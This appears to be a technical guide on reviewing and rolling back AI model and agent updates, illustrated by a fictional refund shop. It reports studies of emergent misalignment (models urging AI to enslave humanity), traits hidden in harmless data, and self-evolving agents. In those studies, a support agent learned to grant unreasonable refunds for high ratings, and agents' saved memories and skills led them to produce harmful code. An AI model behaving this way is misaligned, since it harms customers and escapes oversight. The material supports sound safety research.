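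At version 8's error rate, the full 20,000 sessions a day would produce about 40 wrong refunds an hour, costing €3,200. Assume that the fraud against version 7 costs €1,000 an hour and that version 9 will take five hours to prepare. The shop could also send all refunds to employees. Handling about 133 refunds an hour, at three minutes each, would occupy seven people, each paid perhaps €25 an hour.

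| Until version 9 is ready | Cost over five hours |
|---|---|
| Keep version 8 | €16,000 |
| Restore version 7 | €5,000 |
| Send refunds to employees | €875 |

Employees are the cheapest choice if the shop can find seven at short notice. Otherwise, it could restore version 7 with a much lower refund limit. The fraud figure is the least certain, because fraudsters who notice that the old trick works again may use it more than before.

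The shop also needs to stop anyone from restoring version 7 by accident. An engineer woken at night may restore the last version marked as good, and an automatic rollback certainly will. As soon as the shop learns about the trick, it should mark version 7 as unsafe and prepare a repaired copy, with its own manifest and tests, as the new fallback.

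## Why can a change to model weights not be reviewed like a change to code?

The refund shop wants to keep version 8's resistance to fraud but fix its misreading of the returns deadline. If engineers had written both behaviours as code, a reviewer could look for the faulty lines and delete them. But both behaviours may have come with the new model snapshot, which has no such lines.

A change to model weights is hard to review because nobody can yet compare two weight files and tell what the new model will do differently, or reliably remove one effect of training and keep the rest. That is why OpenAI had to withdraw its whole sycophantic update instead of one reward signal. Reversing a change is usually easy, since anyone who kept the old weight file can load it again and have exactly the old model. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to keep the pinned snapshot available, but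 that is a commercial problem.

The evidence comes from two experiments published in *Nature* in 2026 and from many preprints. Most of the preprints use small open-weight models, which are far weaker than the models companies now deploy.

### What one training step changes

A reviewer of code compares two versions line by line. Each line has a readable purpose, and the reviewer can search for the other parts of the program that use it. Training changes a model differently:

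new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

L measures the model's error on the current examples, ∂L/∂w is how much that error would rise if the weight w rose slightly, and η sets the size of the step. The training software applies this update to every weight it is allowed to change, often billions of them, and repeats it for thousands of steps. This produces a list of tiny numerical differences, with no comments to explain them.

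A toy model with two weights shows why a change to weights is hard to interpret. A shop uses the model to score each customer's message as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two features of the message, and to pay a refund if the score is above 0.5. Both weights start at 0.3. The model wrongly pays a refund in session A, so the shop trains it on that session, and both weights fall by 0.1.

| Session | x₁ and x₂ | Correct decision | Score before | Score after |
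|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | Refuse | 0.6, pays | 0.4, refuses |
| B | 2 and 0 | Pay | 0.6, pays | 0.4, refuses |

Training fixed session A and broke session B, which was not in the training data. The files differ only in two numbers, which each fell by 0.1, and nothing in that difference shows that session B was affected. In a language model, the overlap is much harder to trace. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) describes "feature superposition", in which a model represents several features along the same internal dimensions, so they interfere with one another.

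The argument goes back to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a Google paper that called it the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, training may give every other input a different weight. The paper extends the principle to learning settings, data selection and "essentially every other possible tweak". Even correcting an input can make predictions worse, because a model trained on an input that was always slightly wrong has learned to allow for the error.

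Sculley and colleagues described experience with the prediction systems of their time and did not measure how much changes. "Everything" is an exaggeration if it means that every behaviour changes noticeably, but the practical difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand which ones will.

### Sixty tasks that used to work

Suppose the old model solves 800 of 1,000 test tasks and the new one solves 840. These totals don't show whether the new model still solves all the tasks the old one did.

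| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeded | 740 | **60** |
| Old model failed | 100 | 100 |

The new model solves 100 tasks that the old one could not, and fails 60 that the old one solved. The same totals would fit any number of new failures from 0 to 160. A paired test like the one described earlier would compare the 100 wins with the 60 losses and find a clear improvement, which is correct on average. But if these tasks were typical of the shop's work, the new model would fail in 1,200 sessions a day that the old one would have handled.

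Researchers call these cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined them for image classifiers and counted them as a share of all tasks, which is 6% here. Others divide by the number of tasks the old model solved, which gives 7.5%. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that negative flips were common in language models too, even after very small changes to training.

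Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted flips in real updates to open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters. These are some of their results:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Tasks lost, of those the old model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
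| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MATH (harder maths) | +7.5 | 180 of 3,437 (5.2%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

In one case, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

The high rates on MMLU-Pro partly reflect luck. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and Qwen2.5 got only about 40% right. If Qwen2.5 guessed correctly and Qwen3 guessed wrongly, that counts as a regression although neither model knew the answer. Sheng and Lu recorded one answer per model and task, and they mention earlier work arguing that repeated answers would measure changes more reliably. But the shop can't dismiss all flips as lucky guesses, because Qwen2.5 had solved most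 of the problems in both maths tests and Qwen3 failed some of the ones it had solved.

#### Predicting the failures

If the shop could tell which requests were likely to flip, it could send those to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as low confidence from the new model or a large difference between the two models' predictions. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a flip as riskier than another task chosen at random, so a score of 50% is no better than chance.

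On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 82% to 85% among tasks the old model was known to have solved. An operator doesn't know whether the old model would have solved a live request, and without that knowledge the score fell to between 59% and 63%. On harder maths and on coding, comparisons between the models more often added information. No sign worked best for every task and update.

In three cases, Sheng and Lu then compared the two models to pick the riskiest 10% of requests and sent those back to the old model. This repaired 27% to 31% of the flips but also discarded correct answers from the new model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one case, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third. The 1.8-point gain was on a small set of coding tasks with only 17 flips, and the researchers had chosen the warning signs after seeing the results. Most customers of closed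 models could not use the method, because providers don't expose the internal values it needs.

#### Training the new model to agree with the old one

A developer with access to the weights can try to prevent flips. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) set each weight between its old and new values. In their classification tests, this reduced flips without losing the new model's gain in accuracy.

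At Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024, *MUSCLE*) trained a version of the new model to be compatible with the old one. Training pulls this version towards the new model where it already predicts the next word correctly, and towards the old model where it doesn't. When they updated Llama 1 to Llama 2 without this step, accuracy on a test of language understanding rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but the answers to 10.3% of all the questions changed from right to wrong. The compatible version reduced that to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Some of the reduction may reflect the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes overall will tend to make fewer new ones.

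The method helped least where the new model was much better than the old one. Flips rose slightly in one such update, and accuracy on maths fell by three points in another. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that training a new model towards an old one may carry over the old model's biases. The shop would want the new model to agree with version 7 about the returns deadline, but not about the fraudsters' trick.

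### Narrow training with broad effects

Nobody can review the weights directly, but a reviewer could read the new training examples and try to judge what the model will learn from them. Two lines of research suggest that this is much less informative than it sounds.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice. The researchers call this emergent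 misalignment and also found it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

A reviewer of the training data would have seen bad code, with nothing about the rights of humans, and expected a model that writes bad code.

#### Replications and doubts

Other teams have produced the same effect with different training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each trained narrowly on medicine, finance or sports. The models answered each of 168 questions outside those fields eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned.

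The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each. Susceptibility varied widely and was not clearly related to model size. Deception increased more consistently than other bad behaviours. The paper warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold for calling an answer misaligned and the questions chosen. Its human check relied on one person.

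*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow training, but found the effect more brittle than earlier reports suggest. It attributes part of the effect to quirks of the datasets and choices in the evaluation. This brittleness is only limited reassurance for an operator, because a fault that comes and goes with small changes in training is also harder to test for.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment usually spread most to the same kind of task, even when the subject changed. When tutoring in other subjects, a model trained to be a harmful tutor misbehaved more than one trained to write harmful critiques. So if the shop fine-tunes its agent to refuse refunds, its first tests should check whether the agent now refuses other requests, such as to cancel an order or delete an account.

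#### Why would it spread?

According to Nature Asia's English summary, the researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces such behaviour in general, although how it spreads remains unclear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Narrow training shifted the activations for training questions and for unrelated test questions in similar directions. One would expect this if the two sets of questions share internal features, like the shared weights in the toy model.

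The same team tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no strong example. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about another study, reports that a general tendency to misbehave fitted the training examples better than a narrow one did. Although that account is second-hand, the two findings together suggest that training may produce the broad change more easily than the narrow one.

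### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Emergent misalignment at least starts with visibly bad examples. In subliminal learning, the examples look harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues published the original experiments in *Nature* in 2026, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended them. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
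2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 different questions and 100 answers to each.

The student often names the cat more than it did before. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the original condition for this, which is that the student and teacher must share a base model. That condition is easy to meet in practice. If the shop fine-tunes a model on conversations that another copy of that model wrote, its reviewers could read every conversation and still miss what the copy passed on.

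#### How often it happens

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central claim, but the effect's strength varied with the trait, the task and the model, and some models did not show it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight of its new training tasks. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had teacher models paraphrase ordinary text and filtered the paraphrases strictly for meaning. Two of five traits still passed strongly to the student model, two weakly and one not at all. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student became the teacher of the next. A trait that reached the first student usually faded slowly over the generations but did not disappear.

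Testing only for the teacher's trait can miss what the student learned. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how training changed the student's probability of naming each one. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher whose favourite was emerald could raise the student's probability of naming green more than its probability of naming emerald.

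Nief and colleagues found that the student's system prompt can switch the trait on and off. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. These are the shares of answers that mentioned wolves afterwards:

| System prompt during the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI…" (as in training) | 97.9% |
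| None | 13.0% |
| "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…" | 0.9% |

The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. The weights are identical in all three rows. A team that tested these weights with the Qwen prompt would find nothing wrong, but could then bring out the trait by rewording one line of its instructions.

The effect also depended on the training method. It was strongest when training changed a moderate number of weights, and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of them. They conclude that it is a fragile side effect of one popular method. That may hold for the models they tested, but the effect also appeared in the original experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. According to Nature Asia, the original researchers caution that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that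 more complex ones need further study.

#### How numbers can carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes three explanations for how a teacher model's trait passes to a student, which may all be partly right. The first is that a model's weights tie some words to unrelated numbers. In one model, making "owl" more likely also made "087" more likely, and vice versa. The second is that the trait passes mainly through the few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. When researchers excluded those positions from training, the trait mostly stopped passing. The third is that the teacher's instruction acts like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector because this helps it imitate the teacher.

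All three explanations depend on the model's knowledge of owls being entangled with its habits with numbers. If the two were separate, learning one could not change the other.

### Keeping the change in a removable part

An engineer might reply that training need not touch the original weights at all. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the method that Nief and colleagues studied, freezes them and trains a small addition called an adapter:

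W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a frozen table of weights, and B and A are two much smaller tables. The adapter's rank, r, sets the size of B and A, and α sets how strongly the adapter acts. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

If the shop keeps its adapter as a separate file, it can undo its own fine-tuning completely by no longer adding BA, without replacing the large model. It can also list the adapter and the base model separately in its manifest. An investigator can run the same request with and without the adapter to see whether the adapter caused a fault.

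But removing the adapter removes everything the model learned through it, good and bad. The adapter's smaller file is also no easier to read, and many of the experiments on subliminal learning used adapters. Nief and colleagues could sometimes be more selective. When they switched the adapter off only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, most of the trait disappeared. But they knew exactly which trait they were looking for and could measure it at every attempt.

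An adapter also depends on its base model. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that developers have to retrain every adapter when the base changes. The shop can't move an adapter from version 7's model to version 8's, so keeping old adapters is useful only if it also keeps the matching base models.

### Testing training changes separately and together

If a developer can't tell what each change does by reading the resulting weights, they can find out by training the model with and without it. Suppose a developer plans two changes and measures how often the model flatters users.

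| Training | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 5% |
| First change only | 6% |
| Second change only | 6% |
| Both changes | 15% |

Each change adds one point by itself, so together they should give about 7%. The other eight points come from the interaction between the changes, which testing each one separately would not have revealed. This resembles OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

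Testing every combination of two training changes takes four training runs, and testing every combination of five takes 32. To find inputs that contribute little, Sculley and colleagues recommend leaving out one at a time, which takes fewer runs. Applied to five training changes, this method takes six runs, one with all five changes and five that each leave out a different one. It can miss a fault that either of two changes would cause alone, because the fault remains when only one of them is left out.

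Each combination may also need several runs, since even small differences in training cause flips. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* covered 104 combinations of model and dataset but did not repeat them all with different random seeds, which would have taken far more computing power. Its error margins therefore do not include the full variation between training runs. Repeating the full training of a frontier model is not feasible. A provider can test combinations on smaller models or during the last stage of training, but models in that study differed widely, so it is risky to assume that a larger one would react the same way.

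### Comparing the models' internals

Model diffing tries to do for models what a line-by-line comparison does for code. One common tool is the crosscoder. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers run both models on the same large collection of text and record their activations.
2. They train a dictionary of "latents", each of which ideally stands for one concept, to reconstruct the activations from only a few latents at a time. Every latent has one direction in the old model and one in the new.
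3. They look for latents with a direction in only one model. If the latent belongs only to the new model, training may have added that concept.
4. They read the texts that activate the latent, and may strengthen it artificially to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

Model diffing is appealing because nobody has to guess the fault beforehand. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with different designs, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. A shop that changes providers would need that kind of comparison, but it would be possible only if both providers published their weights.

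The method can mistake a concept that both models use for a new one, and *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies two ways this can happen. Training rewards a simple dictionary, so it may delete the old model's direction for a concept that the old model does use. Or the old model may express the concept through a combination of other latents, so the crosscoder lists the concept separately as belonging only to the new model.

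It can also miss small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes, and proposes a variant designed for them. Subtle changes matter most here, since a shop would probably notice a large one without a special tool. Simpler internal measurements have not done well either. *An Emergent Mirage* tracked adapters and training signals as models became misaligned, and changes in them did not reliably coincide with the change in behaviour.

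A diff of two models can suggest where to look for problems, but a diff that finds nothing does not show that the update is safe. It can miss changes, whereas a code diff shows the reviewer every changed line.

### Comparing what the models do

Differences in how two models behave are easier to interpret than differences in their weights. Sculley and colleagues suggest measuring results separately for different slices of the data. The refund shop could then see if a new model did worse on damaged goods while improving overall.

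More sensitive tools compare probabilities as well as finished answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* took pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and measured whether training made the misaligned one relatively more likely. In a small validation set, it did so for nine of ten pairs in each of the three models. Such a measure can show a shift before the model writes a bad answer. But one of the misaligned models had produced the answers, so the test may be better at detecting the kind of misbehaviour already found. Zhao and Zhong's method can detect a wider range of changes because it tracks 30 possible answers at once. A test for emerald would reveal an unexpected preference for green, but not a preference for owls.

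These comparisons can reveal only the behavior that their questions and prompts bring out. In the wolf experiment, changing the prompt alone moved the same model from 0.9% to 97.9%. The shop should therefore compare models under the exact instructions it plans to use, and repeat the comparison whenever it edits those instructions.

### Editing and unlearning

Once the shop knows of a fault, it wants to remove only that fault. Model editing makes a small, calculated change to selected weights to alter one fact or behaviour. Unlearning aims to make a model act as if it had never seen certain examples. The sure way to do this is to retrain without those examples, but retraining is expensive and changes the model in other ways, so most methods adjust the existing weights.

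In the toy model, an edit can fix one session without harming another and still break a third. The shop wants to correct session A without harming session B, so it lowers only w₂, from 0.3 to 0.1. Session A now scores 0.4 and B still scores 0.6, as intended. But in session C, where x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 3, the customer is also owed a refund. The original model gave C a score of 0.9, and ordinary training on A would have left it at 0.6. After the edit, C scores 0.3 and the agent refuses the refund. Weights of 0.28 and 0.2 would have handled all three sessions correctly, but the shop could have found them only if it had known to include C. A large model has far more possible harmless edits, but it also has far more sessions that nobody thought to list.

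Experiments on repairing misaligned models give some idea of how this works in practice, although they used steering or further training instead of editing selected weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, then tried to repair it by steering its activations towards honesty with two methods, StTP and StMP.

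| Model | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | Score on a separate honesty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the risky training | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After it | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Steered with StTP | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Steered with StMP | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering removed 40% to 50% of the misaligned answers. The repaired model also scored well above the original on the honesty test, so its behaviour differed from that of both the original and the misaligned model. An operator who looked only at the honesty test would think the repair had succeeded completely, even though at least one answer in five was still misaligned.

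Further training on good examples can have a wider effect. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that this realignment reduced misalignment across many tasks, including tasks not covered by the training. The entanglement that had spread the misalignment also helped the realignment spread. Misalignment can also spread again. *An Emergent Mirage* put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, so a model that behaves well after realignment may still be easy to misalign again.

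Simple traits look easier to isolate. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a single vector carried a preference for tigers from teacher to student in one Llama model. Blocking a trait during training may also be easier than removing it later. In its own tests, the method presented in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* identified and prevented the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. Both results concern animal preferences, and a model may not represent a misread returns deadline as simply.

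If the shop does edit its model, the result is a new candidate and needs fresh tests. The shop should check that the deadline fault has gone, and replay the sessions that the unedited model handled correctly to look for new failures. It should also keep the unedited weight file, because loading that file will undo a bad edit exactly, which a second edit probably won't.

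## What if the agent writes its own prompts, skills and memories?

An agent that writes its own prompts, skills and memories learns by changing that text, while its model's weights stay the same. The refund shop can read every note and instruction its agent writes for itself, which it can't do with the changes that training made to the weights. If the agent saves a wrong returns deadline, an employee can correct or delete that one sentence.

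The evidence comes from preprints that tested agents on benchmarks and in simulations. None tested a self-changing agent during months of real work for customers.

### How an agent learns without training

In automatic prompt optimisation, a program runs the agent on example tasks, has a language model write variants of the prompt, scores them and keeps the best. Zhang and colleagues' paper on the *Autogenesis* protocol compares several methods. MIPRO searches for the combination of instructions and worked examples that scores best on training tasks. In GEPA, a model reads records of earlier runs and suggests what to change. TextGrad passes written criticism back through the steps of a program, much as ordinary neural network training passes back numerical errors.

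Other methods change the agent while it works. It may add a line to its standing instructions after each mistake, or save a skill, usually as a file called SKILL.md that describes how to do a recurring job. With long-term memory, the control code searches the stored entries for those that resemble the new request and adds a few to the model's text. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as

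y = π([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new task, M(x) is the set of retrieved entries, π is the model and y is its output. So y can change whenever the agent saves a new entry.

### Why a readable edit can still surprise

Anyone could read the word limits in Claude Code's prompt, but Anthropic still missed their effect in weeks of testing. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They used AFlow, a program that searches for better sequences of steps, to improve an agent's programming. At first, the agent wrote one answer in a single step. After 20 rounds of optimisation, it wrote three answers independently and combined them in a final step.

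When the agent used this method to improve its code, its refusals on a test that asks for harmful programs fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final step could favor a more detailed answer, which for a harmful request was sometimes the more dangerous one. Instructing the agent to consider safety in that step only reduced the harmful share to 77.5%.

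Self-written changes also have no natural release point. Suppose the refund agent saves a general lesson in 1% of its sessions, or 200 lessons a day. A 1% canary would need about eight days to detect a three-point fall in the success rate. By then, the agent would have saved 1,600 more lessons, so the canary would have tested a configuration the agent no longer uses.

The shop can create a release point by having the agent put its lessons on a waiting list. Once a week, the shop adds the accepted ones to a frozen library, which gets its own line in the manifest. The agent therefore starts using each lesson up to a week late. If a release of 1,400 lessons is faulty, engineers can find the lesson causing the fault in at most 11 rounds by testing half of them, then half of the faulty half, and so on. This works only if one lesson causes the fault on its own.

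### Autogenesis: one procedure for every part

Zhang and colleagues propose a common procedure for updating all of an agent's parts. One layer of their protocol keeps a registry of the parts and their versions, and another controls how they change. An operator could therefore replace the method for proposing changes without rebuilding the registry.

The registry holds five types of resource:

- prompts, which contain instructions;
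- agents, which contain decision logic, such as how a planner divides up a task;
- tools, including local code, remote tools and skills;
- environments, which are runnable models of the agent's surroundings, such as the rules for moving on a map;
- memory, meaning the policies for storing and retrieving information.

Each resource has a record:

c = (e, v, η, θ, F), where e = (n, d, φ, g, m)

In the outer brackets, v is the resource's version, η its implementation, θ the settings used to start it, and F the descriptions a model reads to learn how to use it. The term e contains the name n, a description d, the mapping φ from inputs to outputs, an edit marker g and other metadata m. The update procedure may change the resource only if g is 1, though a resource frozen with g = 0 can still run. The protocol never allows edits to execution records, so an agent can't improve its results by rewriting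 the evidence of a failure.

The marker offers less protection than it seems to. In one of the worked cases, the system needed an agent that could add up a spreadsheet in a way people could check. The built-in agent was frozen, so the system registered a new one. That was legitimate, but a refund agent could get around frozen refund instructions in the same way, so the shop would have to control who can register new resources. Also, the registry's own software enforces the marker, not the operating system, so an agent with direct access to the underlying files might ignore it.

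#### From reflection to commit

Suppose the refund agent keeps asking customers for order numbers they have already given. The update cycle would run as follows:

1. **Reflect:** A model reads the record of the session and suggests a cause, perhaps that the instructions ask for the number too early.
2. **Select:** It chooses an editable resource to change, in this case the prompt.
3. **Improve:** It writes a candidate prompt while the current one stays in use.
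4. **Evaluate:** The system checks the candidate against stated criteria.
5. **Commit:** If the candidate passes, the registry records a new version. If it fails, the current version stays, and the next reflection can use the failed assessment.

The cycle can also revise the answer to the current task, which the protocol does not save as a permanent resource.

When an agent writes its own updates, their reliability depends on the evaluation step. In the worked cases, the checks examined something concrete, such as the data that a new spreadsheet tool returned. Even so, a generated map environment passed its initial interface checks and then moved the player incorrectly. In the science and maths tests, the model that proposed a change also judged it, in a separate call and without the correct answer, so it may approve its own mistake.

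#### Publishing and binding

Committing a version only publishes it. Sessions already bound to an earlier version don't all switch automatically.

When the operator restores an earlier version, the active configuration, the version record and the version that later work is bound to must all agree. If the shop restores prompt 12 but its agents still look up prompt 13, the rollback has failed. If it corrects only the version record, investigators will blame the wrong prompt.

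#### What the benchmarks measured

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on the 198 graduate-level questions of GPQA-Diamond. These are four of the five methods they compared:

| Method | Correct answers | Output tokens (word fragments) per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 285 of 594 | 299 |
| Best of three answers, chosen by a model | 315 of 594 | 1,033 |
| Up to two revisions of the answer | 321 of 594 | 1,141 |
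| Revising both prompt and answer | 351 of 594 | 1,838 |

Revising both gained about five percentage points over revising only the answer, but used 61% more output. On the AIME 2025 maths problems, revising both got 12 of 90 answers right and revising only the answer got 9, a difference too small to mean much. With GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, revising both scored 134 of 198, compared with 136 for revising either one alone.

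In a programming test with 100 problems, revising the code raised the number solved from 79 to 87 in Python and from 75 to 95 in Kotlin. But the revising agent could submit up to three times and see the results, while the baseline submitted once.

These gains come largely from further attempts at the same task. They don't show whether a prompt saved after one task helps with the next, which an operator needs to know before keeping it. The memory case comes closer to showing this kind of benefit. After an update to the retention policy, a search of 45 records returned eight of the task's constraints instead of none. But the new policy also added storage, and the test did not measure whether the agent's work improved.

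The protocol's designers acknowledge that it also depends on a trustworthy registry and version store, so it offers no defence if someone corrupts them. It still can't undo actions the agent has already completed in the outside world, and none of the worked cases tests recovery from a faulty version.

### When ordinary experience makes an agent less safe

Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself lead to undesirable or harmful results. One of their experiments closely resembles the refund shop. A simulated customer-service agent saved its experiences over 100 conversations, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings.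 This was a very small test of one simulated agent, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

In a larger test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B distilled strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. It produced harmful code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision reduced that share to 13.1%.

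One might suspect that the longer text simply distracted the model. Zhao and colleagues tested this with agents that had gathered memories only from harmless tasks. They compared each agent with a version whose instructions they had padded to the same length. These are the percentages of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out:

| Model | No memories | With memories | Same length, no memories |
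|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase. The researchers read cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that the memories mainly described how to complete tasks. An agent that retrieves several examples of completed tasks seems more likely to complete the next one, even if it should refuse. Retrieving more entries made this worse. In a separate test with fixed memories, harmful behaviour increased for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

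Saving examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer legitimate tasks. For the refund agent, that could mean turning away customers who are owed money.

These tests used deliberately harmful requests, which most customers never make, so the percentages don't predict how often a shop's agent would cause harm. But the tests do show a weakness in approving memories one at a time. If the entries are harmless individually but harmful together, a careful reviewer could approve every one. The halving method would also fail, because no single lesson causes the harm. The shop has to test the whole library before each release, and include requests that the agent should refuse.

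#### Tools that were safe in their first job

Shao and colleagues also gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The agent could build a tool for the first task and reuse it in the second, where security might matter more. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, and GPT-4o had the highest rate at 76%. The tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5% of tasks. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for example by leaving out a necessary check, so inspecting the code of each new tool would have missed nearly half of the failures.

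Agents were worse at judging other people's code. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects. When asked to turn these samples into tools, even the best of six models refused only 7.3% of them. That model refused 69.0% when the researchers told it to assess safety first.

### Skills that repeat a harmful job

A saved skill can cause harm even when the later request is innocent. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files, which may contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard setup. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files again.

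Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested for this in 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated three malicious tasks with three related harmless ones for 18 tasks, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers cleared everything between tasks except the skill library, so any lasting change had to come from there. They tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all using the same language model.

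All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 went on to cause harm there. Learning also improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so an operator who watched only the success rate might have considered it a success. On average, the agents caused harm in 13.1% of the final tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5%.

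This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' findings because the two experiments measured different things. Harmless experience made agents more likely to obey a harmful request, while malicious experience made them do harm without being asked.

A few malicious tasks may be enough to increase harm. In a test of two combinations, harm rose from 16.0% before any malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The increase is more informative than the levels, because the starting figure is hard to reconcile with the near-zero harm that agents without saved skills caused elsewhere in the study.

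Mao and colleagues then tried to repair the process with a method called SafeEvolve. A critic reads each new skill together with its lineage, a record of the skill's origin, revisions and results. A second program can delete or narrow the unsafe passages but can't add text. SafeEvolve retires skills that keep causing harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on harmless test tasks, and otherwise puts the original in a reversible quarantine.

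They compared these with other protections on one agent, using two learning methods. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Protection | Final tasks with harm | Final tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 of 150 | 80 of 150 |
| SecureClaw, an existing rule-based tool | 7 of 150 | 90 of 150 |
| SafeEvolve | 6 of 150 | 61 of 150 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 8 of 150 | 78 of 150 |

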